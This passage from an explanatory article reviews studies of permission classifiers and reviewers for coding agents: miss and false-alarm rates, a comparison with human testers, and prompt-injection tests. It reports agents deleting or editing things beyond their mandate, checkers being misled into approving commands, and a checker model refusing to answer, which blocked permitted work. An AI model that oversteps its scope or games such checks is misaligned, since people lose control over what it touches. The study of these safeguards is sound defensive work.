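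The figure of 17% corresponds to nine misses among 52 actions. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula for a 95% interval (Wilson's) is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which gives a range from roughly 9% to 30%.

Anthropic drew the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore contains no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, which adds to the uncertainty. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

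Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude Code without any checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully approved every action. It called the mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### Requests that leave the target open

In April 2026, researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich published the first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. The purpose was always clear, but many requests were vague about which items the agent was allowed to touch, and the test environment contained similar items that were off limits. An answer key listed the permitted targets for each request.

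Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second Claude model judged whether each action stayed within the answer key. A person rechecked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| Route | Out of scope, blocked | Out of scope, allowed | Permitted, blocked | Permitted, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits inside the project (never checked) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
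| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 out-of-scope actions (81%), partly because file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions, never reach the classifier. The project folder held the test environment's records of jobs and stored files, and Claude often edited these records directly when the expected command was unavailable. As with the word list in *Deep Ignorance*, the fault was in a hand-written rule, in this case the one that treats project edits as harmless, so a better classifier would not have caught these edits.

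The classifier also missed 64 (70%) of the 91 out-of-scope actions that did reach it. It blocked the other 30%, but it also blocked 32% of the permitted actions, so on these tasks a block was almost no evidence that an action was unauthorised. When the request concerned a high-impact system, the classifier was stricter with both permitted and out-of-scope actions. Overall misses fell from 88% to 75%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%.

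Ji and colleagues consider their result consistent with Anthropic's 17% because Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work, while their own test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The 70% rate lies far outside the range of 9% to 30%, so the difference between the workloads must be real, and neither figure can be used in place of the other. The test covered only one agent model and four artificial kinds of task. Auto mode still helped slightly in this test, where Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% without any checks.

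### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released a similar check for Codex in April 2026 but put it at the boundary of the sandbox where Codex normally works. The sandbox limits the files the agent can change and cuts off its network access. Most actions inside it need no approval. Previously, the user had to approve any action that crossed the boundary, unless a rule already allowed it. With Auto-review, a second agent can approve the action instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

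*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI made the change. Users tired of prompts were switching off the sandbox, approving commands they did not understand, or writing allow rules so broad that little protection remained. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

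In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer stopped the agent in 90.3% of cases where it overreached. These cases were made up for the test, so the 9.7% miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

The sandbox still confines every action unless the reviewer approves it to run outside. But it is no longer guaranteed that an action crosses the boundary only with a person's consent or under a written rule. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they do not expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. The reviewer never evaluates what the agent does inside the sandbox.

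### Rules that nobody had stated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 maintenance requests in November on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on a third agent, Qwen Code. The checkers missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%).

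Most of these misses occurred because the checker lacked the relevant rule. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of the agent's earlier actions. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files for certain tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit, so the checker could not apply it. A user who had to approve the deletion would have known the limit, because it was their own intention. The old safeguard, user approval, therefore had access to information that the checker lacks, even if tired users seldom applied it.

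The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and component the agent was allowed to touch. They ran the checkers on the same recorded actions again, with and without the added sentence.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
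| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the agents reran the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Much of the remedy was therefore a hand-written rule, though in ordinary English. The stated limits were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key. Real users would have to think of the limits in advance, as anyone writing a rule does, and nobody has tested how well the checkers handle an incomplete statement.

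Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule. With the original requests, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Misses fell from ten to one of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions. Claude Code blocks an action when its classifier returns no decision. The same refusals raised false alarms from 23 to 134 on another set of 224 permitted actions.

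The verdicts also varied between runs, whereas a deny rule would have given the same verdict each time. In three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions under the original requests, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Yang and colleagues traced some of the remaining errors to the information the checkers receive. When nine models took the same test, stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of earlier actions cut them to 2%. Without the stated limits, those results did not reduce misses. Claude Code withholds the results of earlier actions from its classifier to protect it from manipulation by hostile text, which leaves some errors about ownership.

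Codex's reviewer does receive such results, but it rates authorisation and risk separately and sometimes lets the risk rating outweigh the authorisation rating. When the limits were stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always noting that the effects were small or reversible.

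### The classifier against 1,053 people

None of these tests measured how often a person would have stopped the same actions. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the research company recorded the tester's answer.

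The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 commands from the same set, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped six, which means 137 were stopped by both.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

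Replacing these testers with the classifier would have stopped 800 commands that they missed and missed six that they caught. A hybrid in which either could block a command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is hardly better than the classifier alone. The testers were also least useful where the classifier failed, refusing 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two kinds of error had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, not six.

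The testers became less attentive as they worked. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

People might read prompts more carefully in their own projects, where they have something to lose. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to judge than the ambiguous actions in the two university studies. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if it used only a few dozen, the 89% is less certain than you would expect from 1,053 trials. But these effects would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

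Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence. Of the sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

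### 720 attempts without a success

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and to try each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

By the rule of three, 720 independent trials without a success put the success rate below 3/720, or about 0.4%. But if the ten attempts at each scenario always succeed or fail together, the test has only 72 independent trials, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%. The appropriate bound lies between the two and applies only to attacks like these.

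The test is even weaker evidence about auto mode itself. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against the latest Claude models. At that rate, 720 attempts without any check would all fail about half the time, so the models' own resistance could explain the whole result. Trajectory Labs also used attacks tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test put little optimisation pressure on the classifier.

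In the same test, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex ran without restrictions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published these figures.

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier further by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the successful attacks that Apollo shared. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Adding deny rules alone could not have caused these new misses. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

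### Hand-written rules around the classifier

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. By late November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

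Anthropic has kept or added several hand-written rules that do not depend on the classifier. Claude Code applies deny rules first, so the classifier cannot approve anything they block. A separate fixed check covers commands that would delete a user's home folder or other critical locations. No allow rule can approve a deletion that this check recognises, and by default the classifier doesn't decide on it. In the terminal, Claude Code asks the user instead and refuses if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and doesn't replace limits set by the operating system.

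Anthropic's "hard denies" are rules written as sentences in the classifier's policy. The built-in one forbids sending code or secrets to outsiders. Neither the user's consent nor an exception can lift these rules, but a language model still decides whether an action falls under them.

Limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", are weaker still. The classifier rereads them before each decision, and Claude Code can lose them when it shortens the record of a long session. Anthropic's documentation advises: "For a hard guarantee, add a deny rule instead."

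Some customers already do this. Vorwerck writes that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and that an engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live systems.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of prompts. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests they do. But the study did not test this kind of selective review, and testers caught only about 17% even early in a session.

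In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also questions whether any version of auto mode could recognise harm hidden in third-party software that an agent seems to have a good reason to run. Willison would rather limit what agents can reach, so that a wrong decision does less damage.

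*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a university study, found evidence for this doubt. On 682 tasks that each contained some danger, an agent without any check caused harm in 19.7%. The rate was 15.0% with a checker that uses fixed rules and passes unclear cases to a language model, and 14.8% with auto mode. The two checkers differed by only one task. Both judge the text of a command, which may not reveal what the program it starts will do.

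The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated workspace and records its effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. A language model then decides whether the user's request covers those effects. If the request doesn't cover them, Caper restores the workspace. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The researchers also built a second set of tasks in which the harm always came from a program started by a harmless-looking command. On those tasks, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

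In this study, auto mode ran with a classifier model from OpenAI and an agent model from another company, so its rates may differ from those of the actual product. Caper used the same two models, which makes its comparison with auto mode fair. Caper can't undo effects that leave the isolated workspace, such as data sent over a network, so it keeps the network off while a command runs.
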